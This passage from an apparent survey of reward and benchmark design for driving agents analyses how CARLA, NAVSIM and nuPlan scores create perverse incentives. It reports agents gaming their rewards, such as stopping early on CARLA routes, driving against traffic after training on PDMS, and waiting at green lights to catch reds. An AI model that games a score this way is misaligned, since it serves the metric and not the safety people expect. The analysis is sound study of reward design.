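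Other caps are less obvious. MetaDrive's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information* describes a simulator that gives only one terminal reward per session. A car that leaves the road and hits another vehicle in the same step therefore receives the penalty for only one of the two. Zhang and colleagues apply one penalty per continuous contact, so scraping along a row of railings incurs the same penalty as touching it briefly.

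Capping the small penalties, by contrast, can improve safety. If comfort penalties are capped at 20 points per session, an agent can never avoid more than 20 points of them by taking a risk. Tesla's formula has a similar cap. It measures hard braking as a share of all but the gentlest braking, and increases in that share above 5.2 per cent don't lower the score further. Under the published formula, hard braking alone cannot lower a day's score below about 55. The drawback is that a driver who has passed the limit has no incentive to brake more gently for the rest of the day.

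### Flat penalties and impact speed

A car is travelling at 15 metres per second when an obstacle appears 12 metres ahead. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 14 metres to stop, so it will hit the obstacle. Braking still reduces the impact speed to 5.7 metres per second and removes 85 per cent of the car's kinetic energy. The table shows how much braking reduces the agent's penalty under three collision penalty rules, where v is the speed at impact.

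| Collision penalty | Impact at 15 m/s | Impact at 5.7 m/s | Saved by braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 + 0.1v | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) | 225,500 | 33,500 | 192,000 |

Under the flat penalty, braking does not reduce the crash penalty, and a 5-point penalty for hard braking lowers the score further. Δp in the threshold is zero, so no crash penalty is large enough to favor braking. A trained agent may still brake, because a neural network tends to respond similarly to similar situations and braking usually prevents a crash. But the reward does not train it to distinguish a slow impact from a fast one.

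The second formula is the strictest collision penalty in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, and the third comes from the crowd-driving reward. The collision penalty in the self-play reward rises only gently with speed, but even that is enough to make braking worthwhile here. Braking lasts about 1.2 seconds and adds 0.12 points in comfort penalties, much less than the 0.9 points it saves. The collision penalty therefore does not have to be enormous, as long as it rises with speed faster than the penalties for braking do.

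Choosing what to scale the penalty by is harder. One town-driving reward in Knox and colleagues' appendix deducts 100 points for hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian and 50 for hitting anything else. That gives the agent a reason to hit a tree instead of a person, but no reason to slow down first. A penalty based on damage would account for both what the agent hits and how fast, but Abouelazm and colleagues note that damage is extremely difficult to calculate outside a simulator. Speed is easy to measure, but the crowd-driving formula uses only the agent's own speed, so a slow car that turns into the path of a fast one loses few points even though the collision may be very violent.

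*Learning Speed Adaptation for Flight in Clutter* (2024) uses a variation on the squared-speed penalty, penalising a drone in proportion to v² when its flight ends early, with no constant added. The penalty for a crash at 0.5 metres per second is then only 1 per cent of the penalty at 5 metres per second. That may be reasonable for a drone, but a car can seriously injure someone at walking pace. The constant in the crowd-driving formula sets a minimum penalty of 500 points for any collision.

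### Charging for the evasive manoeuvre

Shaping terms reward driving that looks normal, so they penalise emergency manoeuvres. If the shaping penalties for a swerve add up to S points, the agent gains by swerving only when Δp × K is greater than S, where Δp is the reduction in crash probability and K is the collision penalty. Knox and colleagues document a highway reward that deducts 0.25 points for a lane change and 10 for a collision, so changing lanes to avoid a hazard is worthwhile only if it cuts the crash risk by more than 2.5 percentage points. The same reward gives 0.5 points for overtaking, which is enough to offset an extra 5 percentage points of crash risk.

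Penalties that apply at every step can make S much larger than it looks. In the reward that Khan Khanzada and Kwon use, a car in the wrong lane loses 20 points per step, and up to 22.5 more for its distance from the planned path. At 20 steps per second, a car that spends two seconds in the wrong lane to avoid an obstacle can lose 1,700 points, compared with 500 for a collision. The collision also ends the session and forfeits later rewards, so avoiding the obstacle may still score better on a long route. Their agents drove on empty streets, so they had no need to swerve around traffic.

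Some reward designs penalise a swerve as heavily as a crash. Another reward in Knox and colleagues' appendix deducts 1 point when a session ends, whether the car hit something or strayed more than 2 metres from a precomputed path. Swerving 2.1 metres from the path to avoid an obstacle therefore incurs the same terminal penalty as hitting it. The agent can still brake, and this reward sets a lower target speed near obstacles, so the problem arises only when it is too late to stop.

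Other shaping terms discourage precautions less drastic than a swerve. The reward functions in the 19 publications Knox and colleagues sampled include one that penalises a car for having its turn signal on, and one that penalises it for hesitating at a stop sign when it has the right of way. A careful human driver hesitates there whenever another car seems unlikely to yield.

One solution is to give back the points a small penalty takes away. Suppose the agent loses 3 points when it moves away from the lane centre and regains them when it returns, or when the session ends for any reason. A complete swerve then has no net effect on the score, but the agent still receives immediate feedback about its position. Potential-based shaping uses this idea, and is one of the methods proven to leave the best policies unchanged. If future rewards are discounted, the designer must adjust the number of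 points returned so that the delay does not change their value.

A simpler fix is to leave out the shaping term. Farama does not reward keeping a safe distance in highway-env, because the car ahead might brake at any time and an agent trained to avoid collisions should learn to leave a gap. This avoids penalising the wrong manoeuvre, but it works only if cars ahead brake often enough in training for the agent to learn this.

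### Crashes a few seconds away

Training algorithms usually multiply future rewards by a discount factor for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.99 and 10 steps per second, the penalty for a crash five seconds away is multiplied by 0.99⁵⁰, which reduces it to about 60 per cent of its full value. If a precaution loses 5 points now and the crash penalty K is 100, the crash probability needed to justify the precaution rises from 5 per cent to 8.3 per cent.

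The effect of discounting depends on both the discount factor and the length of a step. The table shows the calculation for settings that Knox and colleagues collected, partly by writing to the developers.

| Task | Step (seconds) | Discount per step | Weight of a crash 5 seconds away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving through a crowd | 0.1 | 1 | 100% |
| Roundabout | 0.4 | 0.99 | 88.2% |
| Crossing an intersection | 0.2 | 0.99 | 77.8% |
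| Town driving with a preset target speed | 0.1 | 0.99 | 60.5% |
| Racing video game | 0.033 | 0.99 | about 22% |
| Town driving with turn commands | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5% |

With the settings in the last row, a 100-point penalty for a crash five seconds away counts as half a point now. Even if a crash were certain, the agent would not accept a 5-point penalty to prevent it until the crash was less than about 2.8 seconds away.

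That reward also shows how discounting can combine with a penalty for swerving. At each step, the agent gains points equal to its speed in kilometres per hour, up to a limit. It loses 100 points for hitting a pedestrian and 100 for overlapping the opposite lane. Suppose it is travelling at 30 kilometres per hour and must drive in the opposite lane for one second to avoid a pedestrian. If the overlap penalty applies at every step, the agent loses 1,000 points on the detour. Without discounting, it recovers the difference after about three seconds of further driving at 30 points per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, all its future speed reward is worth 30/(1 − 0.9) = 300 points, and the detour penalty is 651. The detour therefore scores −351, compared with −100 for hitting the pedestrian. These scores are calculated from the published weights, and Knox and colleagues do not report an agent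 that behaved this way.

Discounting also rewards delay. If braking carries a 5-point penalty and the discount factor is 0.99 per step, braking one second later reduces the discounted penalty to 4.5 points, so the agent gains by braking late whenever late braking works equally well. Knox and colleagues mention the fear that passengers feel when a driver brakes later than they would like, even if the car was never in danger. Late braking also leaves less room for error if the road is slippery or the agent misjudges the distance.

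Discounting reduces the incentive to crash in one respect, because it shrinks the future penalties that the agent would avoid by crashing. At a discount factor of 0.99, losing 0.5 points per step forever adds up to a discounted loss of only 50 points. For the ring-road agent, that would still have been fifty times the collision penalty.

The direct fix is to choose the discount in seconds, then convert it to steps. At 10 steps per second, the discount factor must be about 0.9995 for a crash ten seconds away to keep 95 per cent of its weight. Training becomes harder as the factor approaches 1, because each action's estimated value depends on more of what happens later.

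### What a larger crash penalty can repair

Raising the crash penalty K helps when the agent's choice changes the probability of incurring it. If braking carries a 5-point penalty, raising K from 100 to 10,000 lowers the crash risk at which braking is worthwhile from 5 per cent to 0.05 per cent. It also makes an evasive lane change worthwhile at a much smaller risk, if the lane change does not carry the same penalty as the crash.

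Raising K is a crude way to correct for the discounting of crashes. In the task where a crash five seconds away keeps only 0.5 per cent of its weight, K would have to be 194 times as large to restore the full penalty. A crash one second away would then carry about 68 times its intended penalty.

A larger K can also stop an agent from crashing to escape other penalties, but it has to exceed the largest loss the agent could escape. On the ring road, that loss was about 2,500 points without discounting, and it would double if the session were twice as long. *Reward Redesign* rejects a fixed penalty because the designer would have to retune it whenever the session length or the scale of the reward changed.

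Every increase in the penalty also makes attempting a difficult manoeuvre less attractive. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) trained cars to merge and to turn across traffic in a simulator. With a penalty of 1,000 points, apparently for collisions, the policies became overly conservative and often did not attempt the manoeuvre. Cornelisse and colleagues explain how this can happen during training. An agent that acts at random hits the edge of the road far more often than it reaches its goal, so most of its feedback is negative and it becomes less likely to accelerate. They recommend ensuring that the agent also receives enough positive rewards early on.

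In other cases, K has no effect on the choice. If a crash is unavoidable and the penalty is flat, the agent incurs K whether it brakes or not. If swerving and crashing incur the same terminal penalty, raising it lowers both scores by the same amount. If the penalty cannot exceed half the return so far, raising its upper limit from 20 points to 2,000 would leave the penalty for a crash after ten metres at 5 points.

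## Multiplied penalties: the CARLA driving score

Some scores deduct a share of what the agent has earned instead of a fixed number of points. The best-known example is the driving score of the CARLA Leaderboard, a public ranking of agents that drive in the CARLA simulator. The organisers changed the score's formula in March 2025, after participants found that a car could score more by stopping partway through a route than by finishing it.

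### Completion times penalty

An agent drives a set of routes, and its score on each one is

driving score = R × P

Here R is the percentage of the route that the agent completes, and P is the infraction penalty, which starts at 1. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0*, each infraction multiplies P by a factor below 1 that depends on the kind of infraction. An agent that completes the route but runs two red lights scores 100 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 49.

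| Infraction | Factor | Number equal to one pedestrian collision |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1 |
| Hitting another vehicle | 0.60 | 1.36 |
| Hitting a static object | 0.65 | 1.61 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 1.94 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 3.11 |

The last column is the implied exchange rate, calculated from the factors. If pⁿ = 0.5, n infractions with factor p reduce the score as much as one pedestrian collision. Running two red lights lowers P to 0.49, so an agent scores slightly higher if it hits one pedestrian instead.

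CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* keeps these factors and adds three infractions. The factor is 0.7 for failing to yield to an emergency vehicle and for taking more than four minutes over a scenario that blocks the road. For driving much more slowly than nearby traffic, the factor can fall as low as 0.7. In both versions, distance driven off the road adds nothing to the score.

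A parked car scores 0, while a car that hits another vehicle halfway along the route and goes no further scores 50 × 0.6 = 30. The score therefore fails the parked-car test that Knox and colleagues applied to rewards. Parking never scores higher than driving, whatever the accident rate, just as with a crash penalty capped at half the return.

### Why stopping early scores more

Each kilometre adds the same number of points to R, but an infraction removes a fixed share of everything earned so far. After 1 kilometre, driving another 100 metres raises the score by 10 per cent. If the only danger is hitting another vehicle, those 100 metres are worth driving as long as the chance of a collision is below 23 per cent. After 10 kilometres, another 100 metres adds 1 per cent, and the limit falls to 2.5 per cent. An agent whose collision risk per 100 metres lies between those limits gains by setting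 off and then stopping partway along the route.

Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, worked out where. Suppose that infractions come at a steady rate and that each kilometre multiplies P by I. If the route is L kilometres long and the agent completes a fraction x of it, then

expected score ≈ 100 × x × I^(Lx)

The derivative with respect to x is 100 × I^(Lx) × (1 + xL ln I), which is zero at

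x = −1 / (L ln I)

Multiplying by L gives the best stopping distance, −1/ln I kilometres, which does not depend on the length of the route. The agent should finish any route shorter than that. Stopping early scores more whenever finishing would bring P below 1/e (about 0.37), which takes two vehicle collisions or three red-light violations.

Zimmerlin and colleagues estimated I = 0.43 for their own agent, equivalent to about 1.7 vehicle collisions per kilometre. With L = 10.3, the score is highest at x = 0.115, which means stopping after 1.18 kilometres. On 10.3-kilometre routes, any agent with I below 0.907 scores higher by stopping early.

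The formula is an approximation because it uses the average number of infractions. By luck, some drives have fewer, and these raise the average score. If every infraction were a vehicle collision, and collisions happened independently at the same average rate, the best distance would be about 1.5 kilometres. Zimmerlin and colleagues stopped their car at 1.5 kilometres, but the reason they gave was that I and L were only estimates.

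### Early stopping in the 2024 competition

Their agent was a version of TransFuser++, a neural network that learns to drive by imitating an expert, using input from cameras and a laser scanner. The expert, PDM-Lite, is a rule-based program with direct access to the simulator's data. The team tested both on the 20 official validation routes, which average 12.4 kilometres and contain around 100 staged traffic scenarios each. The table gives the means of three evaluations.

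| Agent | Stops early | Route completion | Mean P | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ | no | 68.5% | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| TransFuser++ | yes | 11.5% | 0.43 | 5.10 |
| TransFuser++, not trained in the test town | no | 50.2% | 0.10 | 1.08 |
| TransFuser++, not trained in the test town | yes | 10.9% | 0.34 | 3.73 |
| PDM-Lite | no | 92.4% | 0.44 | 40.20 |

Stopping early cut route completion to a sixth and multiplied the score by five, with no change in how the car drove before it stopped. CARLA also deducts nothing when it ends a route after 180 seconds of inactivity, and it applies the penalty for slow driving only when the agent completes a quarter of the route, so a car that stops at 11 per cent avoids it.

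The competition's winner in the category without maps also used early stopping, and its developers described the method openly. *CarLLaVA* (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports the official scores of their camera-only agent at four stopping distances: 3.93 at 1,300 metres, 4.49 at 1,800, 6.87 at 2,100 and 6.35 at 2,400. The runner-up scored 5.18, so stopping 300 metres earlier might have lost the team first place. The scores are noisy, though. Three submissions of the same agent at each of the two longest distances averaged 5.87 and 5.8, with individual scores ranging from 4.8 to 6.8. The car stopped only when its steering was nearly straight, to avoid halting in the middle of an intersection where others might hit it.

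Zimmerlin and colleagues note that no good submission completed much more than 18 per cent of the distance, and conclude that all the good submissions stopped early, whether by design or not. Low completion is weak evidence of a deliberate choice, because UniAD, another agent the team tested, completed only 1.4 per cent of the validation routes with no stopping rule.

### Scoring the frequency of infractions

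Zimmerlin and colleagues proposed a normalised driving score, which replaces P with I:

normalised score = 100 × x × I

They calculate I by dividing the number of infractions of each kind by the distance driven and using the results as exponents. An agent with a steady infraction rate has the same I however far it drives, so its score rises in proportion to x. By this measure, the TransFuser++ agent that kept driving scored 4.94. The version that stopped early scored about 2, judging from its published completion and value of I.

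In this version of the score, the team multiplied every factor by 0.2 to keep the results in a similar range to the old ones, so the factor for hitting a pedestrian became 0.10 and the factor for running a red light became 0.14. This also changed the relative weight of the infractions, which the paper does not discuss. One pedestrian collision now lowers the score only as much as running 1.17 red lights, down from 1.94, or 1.26 stop signs, down from 3.11. Raising every factor to the same power would have lowered the scores without changing these ratios.

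In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) use the normalised score to evaluate a planner that receives the exact positions of surrounding objects instead of camera images. The planner scored 28.6 on the validation routes, or 13.4 without training in the test town, compared with 61.55 for PDM-Lite. They keep the original driving score for shorter routes, which is sensible because running one red light on a 150-metre route is a rate of 6.7 per kilometre. Even with the original penalty factor of 0.7, the normalised score would be 9, compared with an original driving score of 70.

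### The repair of 2025

In announcing version 2.1, CARLA wrote that participants were no longer trying to complete the route but looking for the best moment to stop. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* still multiplies R by P, but P is now

P = 1 / (1 + c₁n₁ + c₂n₂ + …)

where n₁ is the number of infractions of one kind and c₁ its coefficient. The coefficient is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.70 for another vehicle, 0.60 for a static object, 0.40 for running a red light and 0.25 for a stop sign. A single infraction on an otherwise clean drive costs nearly the same as before. One red light, for example, leaves 71 points instead of 70.

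The difference appears when infractions accumulate. If they add k to the sum for every kilometre, the expected score is approximately

100x / (1 + kLx)

and its derivative, 100 / (1 + kLx)², is always positive. An agent with a steady infraction rate therefore always gains by driving on.

The announcement describes the change as a move from an exponential to a linear penalty, but only the sum in the denominator is linear. P is the reciprocal of that sum, so the score falls more slowly as infractions accumulate. A linear penalty, such as 1 minus the sum, would fall to zero after a single pedestrian collision.

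For a weak agent, the curve becomes very flat. An agent that hits 1.6 vehicles per kilometre on a 12.4-kilometre route has 4.5 points after 1.5 kilometres, 6.3 at the halfway point and 6.7 at the end. Stopping early no longer raises its score, but the second half of the route adds only 0.4 points, less than the variation between repeated submissions of the same agent under the old formula.

That collision rate is realistic. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues, 2026) reports results for TransFuser++ on the validation routes, with the new formula and no early stopping. The agent had 1.65 collisions per kilometre, completed 39.3 per cent of the distance and scored 4.44. The paper uses the validation routes because the official test server was inactive, which also means there is little evidence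 yet of how competitors would adapt to the new rules.

### What a later infraction costs

Under both formulas, an agent loses fewer points for an infraction if it has already committed others. The table shows how many points an agent that finishes the route loses for hitting one pedestrian, depending on how many red lights it has run.

| Red lights already run | Cost under 1.0 and 2.0 | Cost under 2.1 |
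|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 1 | 35.0 | 29.8 |
| 2 | 24.5 | 19.8 |
| 4 | 12.0 | 10.7 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 3.3 |

These falling deductions affect the agent's choices differently under the two formulas. Suppose an agent has completed 90 per cent of a route and can either stop or finish at the risk of hitting a pedestrian. With a clean record, finishing scores higher under either formula as long as that risk is below 20 per cent. After four red lights, the limit is still 20 per cent under the multiplied penalty, because the gain from finishing and the loss from a collision have shrunk in the same proportion. Under the 2.1 formula, it rises to 36 per cent. The fix therefore gives an agent with a bad record less reason to be careful.

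Averaging over routes adds another distortion. An agent that finishes ten routes and hits ten pedestrians averages 50 points if it hits one on each route. If it hits all ten on one route, it averages 90 under the old formula and 91 under the new one. A developer also gains more by removing the last infraction from a nearly clean route than one from a route full of collisions.

Pedestrian collisions now carry a slightly heavier penalty relative to running red lights and stop signs. Hitting one pedestrian counts the same as running 2.5 red lights or 4 stop signs, so running two red lights is no longer penalised more than hitting a pedestrian, but running three still is. This comparison does not depend on the agent's earlier record.

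The penalty for waiting is a bigger problem. When a scenario blocks the road, an agent that waits out the four minutes receives the same penalty as for running a red light, and finishes an otherwise clean drive with 71.4 points. An agent that forces its way through scores 100 if all goes well and 58.8 if it hits another vehicle. Forcing its way through therefore gives a higher average score as long as the chance of a collision is below 69 per cent (75 per cent under version 2.0).

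Minor infractions may also have affected a ranking in Koran and colleagues' results. They added a collision-risk detector to TransFuser++ and trained the combination in two ways. The version trained from scratch had 1.58 collisions per kilometre and completed 46.4 per cent of the distance. The version that started from an existing network was worse on both measures, at 1.61 and 41.9 per cent, but had a higher driving score, 5.07 against 4.88. Koran and colleagues attribute the higher score to infractions other than collisions. The differences are small and come from three runs of each version, so they illustrate the trade-off but don't prove it.

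### Short routes and the success rate

Another way to limit the effect of multiplied penalties is to shorten the routes, because long routes turn small differences in skill into very large differences in score. PDM-Lite scored 99 on routes in the test town with one scenario each. If every scenario multiplied P by 0.99, a route with 100 of them would end with P at 0.37, close to the 0.44 that PDM-Lite averaged on the long routes.

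Jia, Yang and colleagues (2024) introduced *Bench2Drive*, a benchmark of 220 routes, each about 150 metres long with a single scenario. They argue that long routes make the driving score too variable. In their example, three runs that each complete 90 per cent of a route, with zero, one and two red lights, score 90, 63 and 44.1. The benchmark still multiplies penalties, but its short routes leave less room for infractions to accumulate. TransFuser++ no longer gains by stopping early, because its best stopping distance, 1.18 kilometres, is about eight times the length of a route.

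The penalty for a collision is no larger on short routes. If a pedestrian steps out halfway along a route, a car that stops there permanently scores 50, and so does a car that hits the pedestrian and finishes the route. If the pedestrian appears earlier, hitting them and finishing scores more than stopping permanently. Stopping briefly and then finishing scores 100, so an agent that can do this has a strong incentive to do it.

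The multiplied score is still widely used. *LEAD* (2025) and *Expand-and-Prune* (2026) report it on Bench2Drive, and *LEAD* and *BLUE* (2026) report it on Longest6 v2, a set of 36 routes of 1 to 2 kilometres. On a 2-kilometre route, an agent still gains by stopping early if its I is below about 0.61. Better agents don't have this incentive, but the exchange rates still affect their ranking. On Longest6 v2, Gerstenecker and colleagues' planner scored slightly higher than PDM-Lite (74.7 to 73), even though its recorded rate of pedestrian collisions was 0.03 and PDM-Lite's was 0.00.

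Bench2Drive also reports a success rate, the share of routes on which the agent reaches its destination in time and without any infraction. This can rank agents differently from the driving score. In Jia and colleagues' tests, an agent called VAD had a driving score of 39.42 and a success rate of 10 per cent, while a version of another agent, TCP, scored 36.78 but succeeded on 26.82 per cent of routes.

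The success rate gives no credit for finishing a route after a collision. But as Gerstenecker and colleagues point out, it doesn't depend on how severe a failure is. Running a stop sign, killing a pedestrian and staying parked all count as one failed route. An agent judged only by its success rate therefore has no reason to avoid further infractions after its first one on a route, or any infractions when it is about to run out of time.

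## Gated scores and their use as training rewards

Under the CARLA driving score, an agent that hits a pedestrian keeps half its points. A gate can remove all of them by multiplying the score by zero. NAVSIM, a benchmark based on recordings of real traffic, uses gates for the most serious driving failures. Some developers also use the NAVSIM score as a training reward.

### The NAVSIM score step by step

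*NAVSIM* (2024) describes a test that starts from a single moment in a recorded drive. The agent receives camera images and other sensor data, its own speed, and an instruction to go left, straight or right. It plans a path for the next four seconds, and a simple simulation moves the car along that path. The agent cannot revise its plan during the simulation, and other road users repeat what they did in the recording, whatever the car does.

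The score for each scene is the Predictive Driver Model Score, or PDMS:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12

| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| NC (no collision) | 0 for hitting a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist; 0.5 for a static object; otherwise 1 |
| DAC (drivable area) | 0 for leaving the road; otherwise 1 |
| EP (progress) | distance along the route, as a share of what a rule-based planner could safely cover |
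| TTC (time to collision) | 0 if a collision would soon follow at the car's current speed and heading; otherwise 1 |
| C (comfort) | 0 if acceleration or jerk exceeds a limit; otherwise 1 |

NC and DAC are the gates. A car that covers 80 per cent of the reference distance smoothly and safely scores (4 + 5 + 2)/12, or 0.92. With a near miss, it scores 0.5, and if it hits a cyclist, it scores 0. The score ignores collisions that are not the agent's fault, such as being hit while standing still.

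A car that stands still although it has room to drive earns no points for progress but keeps those for safety and comfort, so it scores 7/12, or 0.58. A car that collides can score at most 0.5. PDMS therefore passes the parked-car test, which most of the rewards Knox and colleagues examined failed.

Within a scene, no amount of progress can make up for a certain collision, but progress can outweigh the risk of one. If driving on would score 1 without triggering a gate and standing still would score 0.58, driving on has the higher expected score as long as the chance of scoring 0 is below 42 per cent. The gates also do not rank the harms that trigger them, so a car that leaves the road to avoid a cyclist scores 0, the same as if it had hit the cyclist.

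### How averaging restores the trade

A planner's result is its mean score over many scenes, about 12,000 in the standard test set. If a planner that averages 0.9 hits someone in one more scene out of every 1,000, its mean falls by about 0.0009. Progress makes up 5/12 of the weighted average, so an increase of about 0.002 in mean progress offsets the drop.

In scenes where the reference distance is 40 metres, that increase is about 9 centimetres per scene, or 86 metres over 1,000 scenes. In the score, one collision therefore counts the same as 86 metres of progress, as about 2.2 near misses, or as about 5.4 uncomfortable plans. A thousand scenes contain a little over an hour of driving, but the benchmark selects difficult moments, so one collision in that time is not a crash rate for ordinary roads.

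The leading planners' scores are now close enough for such small amounts to matter. *Driving on Registers* (2026) reports a score of 94.6 out of 100 for its best planner, while the human drivers in the recordings score about 95. A collision in one more scene per 1,000 would lower the planner's score by less than 0.1.

Readers cannot recover the trade-off exactly from published averages. *S2Planner* (2026) warns against applying the PDMS formula to the average of each term. Suppose a planner passes the gates in one of two scenes, and its weighted averages are 1 in that scene and 0.5 in the other. Its true mean PDMS is 0.5, but multiplying the two averages across scenes gives 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375.

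### The extended score and nuPlan's score

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) uses an extended version of PDMS with more gates and more weighted terms. The planning simulator nuPlan has a similar score for closed-loop simulation, in which the agent replans as the drive unfolds.

| | PDMS | Extended score | nuPlan closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|
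| Gates | collision, leaving the road | the same, plus driving direction and traffic lights | collision, leaving the road, driving direction, getting stuck |
| Weighted terms | progress 5, time to collision 5, comfort 2 | progress 5, time to collision 5, lane keeping 2, two comfort terms at 2 each | progress 5, time to collision 5, speed limit 4, comfort 2 |
| Length | one 4-second plan | a 4-second plan, then 4-second follow-ups | 15 seconds |
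| Standing still with room to drive | 0.58 | up to 0.69 per stage | 0 |

*DriveVLA-M0* (2026) explains that one of the new comfort terms penalises successive plans that differ too much in acceleration or jerk. The additional terms reduce the weight on progress from 5/12 to 5/16. At a mean score of 0.9 in a single stage, offsetting one more collision in 1,000 scenes now requires progress to rise by about 0.003 instead of 0.002.

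The extended score also gives an agent full marks on any term that the human driver in the recording failed, according to *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026). The agent can therefore briefly enter the opposite lane to pass an obstacle without penalty if the human did too. The same rule could excuse a real collision by the agent in a scene where faulty labels made the human appear to collide. Cao and colleagues added this rule to an earlier version of the score, and *DriveFuture* (2026) uses separate measures to report results from before and after the official ranking adopted it.

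The two-stage test adds scenes that start near where the agent might be after its first plan. The final score is the first-stage score multiplied by a weighted average of the follow-up scores, with more weight on starting points close to the end of the agent's plan. A collision in the first stage still makes the final score zero. But an agent that scores 1 in the first stage and crashes in one of five equally weighted follow-ups can score 0.8. Averaging therefore lets good scores offset bad ones within the test as well as between scenes.

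nuPlan's gate against getting stuck has a different effect. It stops an agent from collecting safety and comfort points by staying parked, but it also gives a stuck car the same score as one that crashes. If an agent can get moving only by forcing its way through traffic, it has nothing to lose by trying.

Cao and colleagues compared the two-stage score with nuPlan's closed-loop score on 83 planners. The two-stage score explained about 80 per cent of the variation in the closed-loop score, while a single-stage test explained 70 per cent. The comparison left out traffic lights, lane keeping and the comfort term for successive plans, because nuPlan did not support them. It also gives little evidence about planners trained specifically to raise the two-stage score.

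### What happens when agents train on the score

In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) investigated that case. They first looked for bad driving that PDMS cannot detect. The software checks whether a car is driving in the correct direction but gives the result zero weight. They built 42 pairs of trajectories across 37 difficult scenes. In each pair, one car followed the route and the other drove at the same speed on a path shifted sideways, against the direction of traffic. Both cars passed the gates, made almost the same progress, and had identical scores for time to collision and comfort.

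The wrong-way cars drove an average of 8.8 metres against traffic, but the mean difference in PDMS was 0.000019. When the team rescored the same trajectories with direction as a weighted term, the wrong-way cars scored 0.157 lower at a weight of 2 and 0.278 lower at a weight of 5. They scored 0.797 lower with direction as a gate.

A model trained on a score may not learn to exploit a gap in it, so Zhu and colleagues compared published models before and after reinforcement learning. ReCogDrive-2B and NoRD both learned first by imitating human driving, then with PDMS as the reward.

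| | ReCogDrive-2B, imitation | After reinforcement learning | NoRD, imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDMS | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.738 | 0.846 |
| Direction compliance | 0.980 | 0.967 | 0.946 | 0.963 |
| Lane keeping | 0.860 | 0.802 | 0.813 | 0.827 |
| Heading jitter (radians) | 0.50 | 1.69 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| Extended score, first stage only | 0.834 | 0.854 | 0.715 | 0.812 |

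ReCogDrive-2B scored higher but drove against traffic more, kept to its lane less well and planned more erratic paths. NoRD improved on every measure in the table. Zhu and colleagues point out that NoRD had more room for improvement. It also chooses from a fixed set of trajectories based on human driving, which may have prevented strange solutions, but the comparison does not isolate that effect.

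ReCogDrive-2B's extended score also rose, even though that score has a gate for direction. Results from a harder set of scenes suggest that fewer departures from the road can outweigh more wrong-way driving in the average. In the first stage of that test, compliance with the road boundary rose from 0.827 to 0.907 while direction compliance fell from 0.984 to 0.956. Over the full two-stage test, the model's score changed from 0.278 to 0.270, too small a difference to tell from no change.

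Changes in one term can also be misleading. PDMS counts progress as zero in any scene that fails a gate. After reinforcement learning, NoRD's mean progress rose by 0.091 even though its planned speed fell slightly, because the share of scenes that passed the gates rose from 81.7 to 92.3 per cent. Progress within the passing scenes stayed almost the same.

The comfort term gives agents little guidance because nearly every plan passes it. Zhu and colleagues counted 410 failures in 291,504 evaluations. The scorer also measures comfort only after a controller has converted the plan into feasible motion, which smooths out many abrupt movements. After reinforcement learning, the average peak acceleration in ReCogDrive-2B's plans rose from 1.14 to 2.84 metres per second squared, but the simulated car's peak rose only from 0.88 to 1.20.

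This dependence on the controller became more serious when the models replanned every half second. In 288 scenes with the controller, reinforcement learning raised ReCogDrive-2B's score from 0.580 to 0.798. When the simulator instead moved the car exactly as planned, reinforcement learning lowered the score from 0.688 to 0.452. Qwen-Drive, another model trained with a similar reward, was tested both ways too. Reinforcement learning reduced the number of scenes in which it left the road from 66 to 27 with the controller, but increased the number from 26 to 111 without it. NoRD improved with or without the controller. Real cars also have controllers, so the results without one do not predict road performance, but they do mean that a higher score may depend on the controller used in the test.

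### Changing a score before training on it

One response is to fix the score before using it as a reward. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* does this with the modified human-rating score described earlier, in which the weight of each graded trajectory depends only on the raters' grades. The model therefore cannot increase the weight of an easy trajectory by driving closer to it.

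The developers trained on 338 recorded sequences and held back 100 for testing. On the held-out sequences, the standard score rose from 7.696 to 8.211, compared with 8.13 for the human drives. Over all 438 sequences, including the training sequences, it rose from 7.369 to 8.631. The larger increase suggests that some of the improvement was specific to the training scenes. The standard score does not measure the path between its two checkpoints, so a higher score does not by itself show that that path improved.

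### CaRL: one source of reward

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, designed a reward in which progress along the route is the only thing that earns points. At each time step, the agent receives

r = ΔRC × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

Here ΔRC is the percentage of the route completed during that step, each p is a penalty factor between 0 and 1, and T is a final penalty for some kinds of failure. A perfect drive earns 100 points in total.

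Each soft penalty multiplies the reward for progress by a factor between 0 and 1. The factor for driving in an oncoming lane is 0, so the agent earns nothing while it stays there. The factor for speeding falls gradually, to 0 at 8 kilometres per hour over the limit. A near miss halves the reward for the next 500 steps, or 50 seconds, and each of six kinds of uncomfortable motion reduces it by about 8 per cent for the same period.

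A session ends at any major infraction: a collision, leaving the road, running a red light or stop sign, straying more than 30 metres from the route, or standing still for more than 90 seconds. T is 1 for a collision or a red light and 0 for the other major infractions. Unlike PDMS, this gives an agent that must either leave the road or hit someone a small incentive to leave the road.

Jaeger and colleagues compared this design with the reward of Roach, an earlier driving agent. Handwritten rules calculate a target speed, position and direction, and Roach's reward adds up shaping terms for matching them. The target speed at a red light is zero, so an agent earns points for standing there. Early in training, some agents learned to stop at green lights and wait for them to turn red. Many later gave this up but still slowed down before green lights, presumably to catch the next red. CaRL's reward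 gives no points for waiting, and its total for a route is finite.

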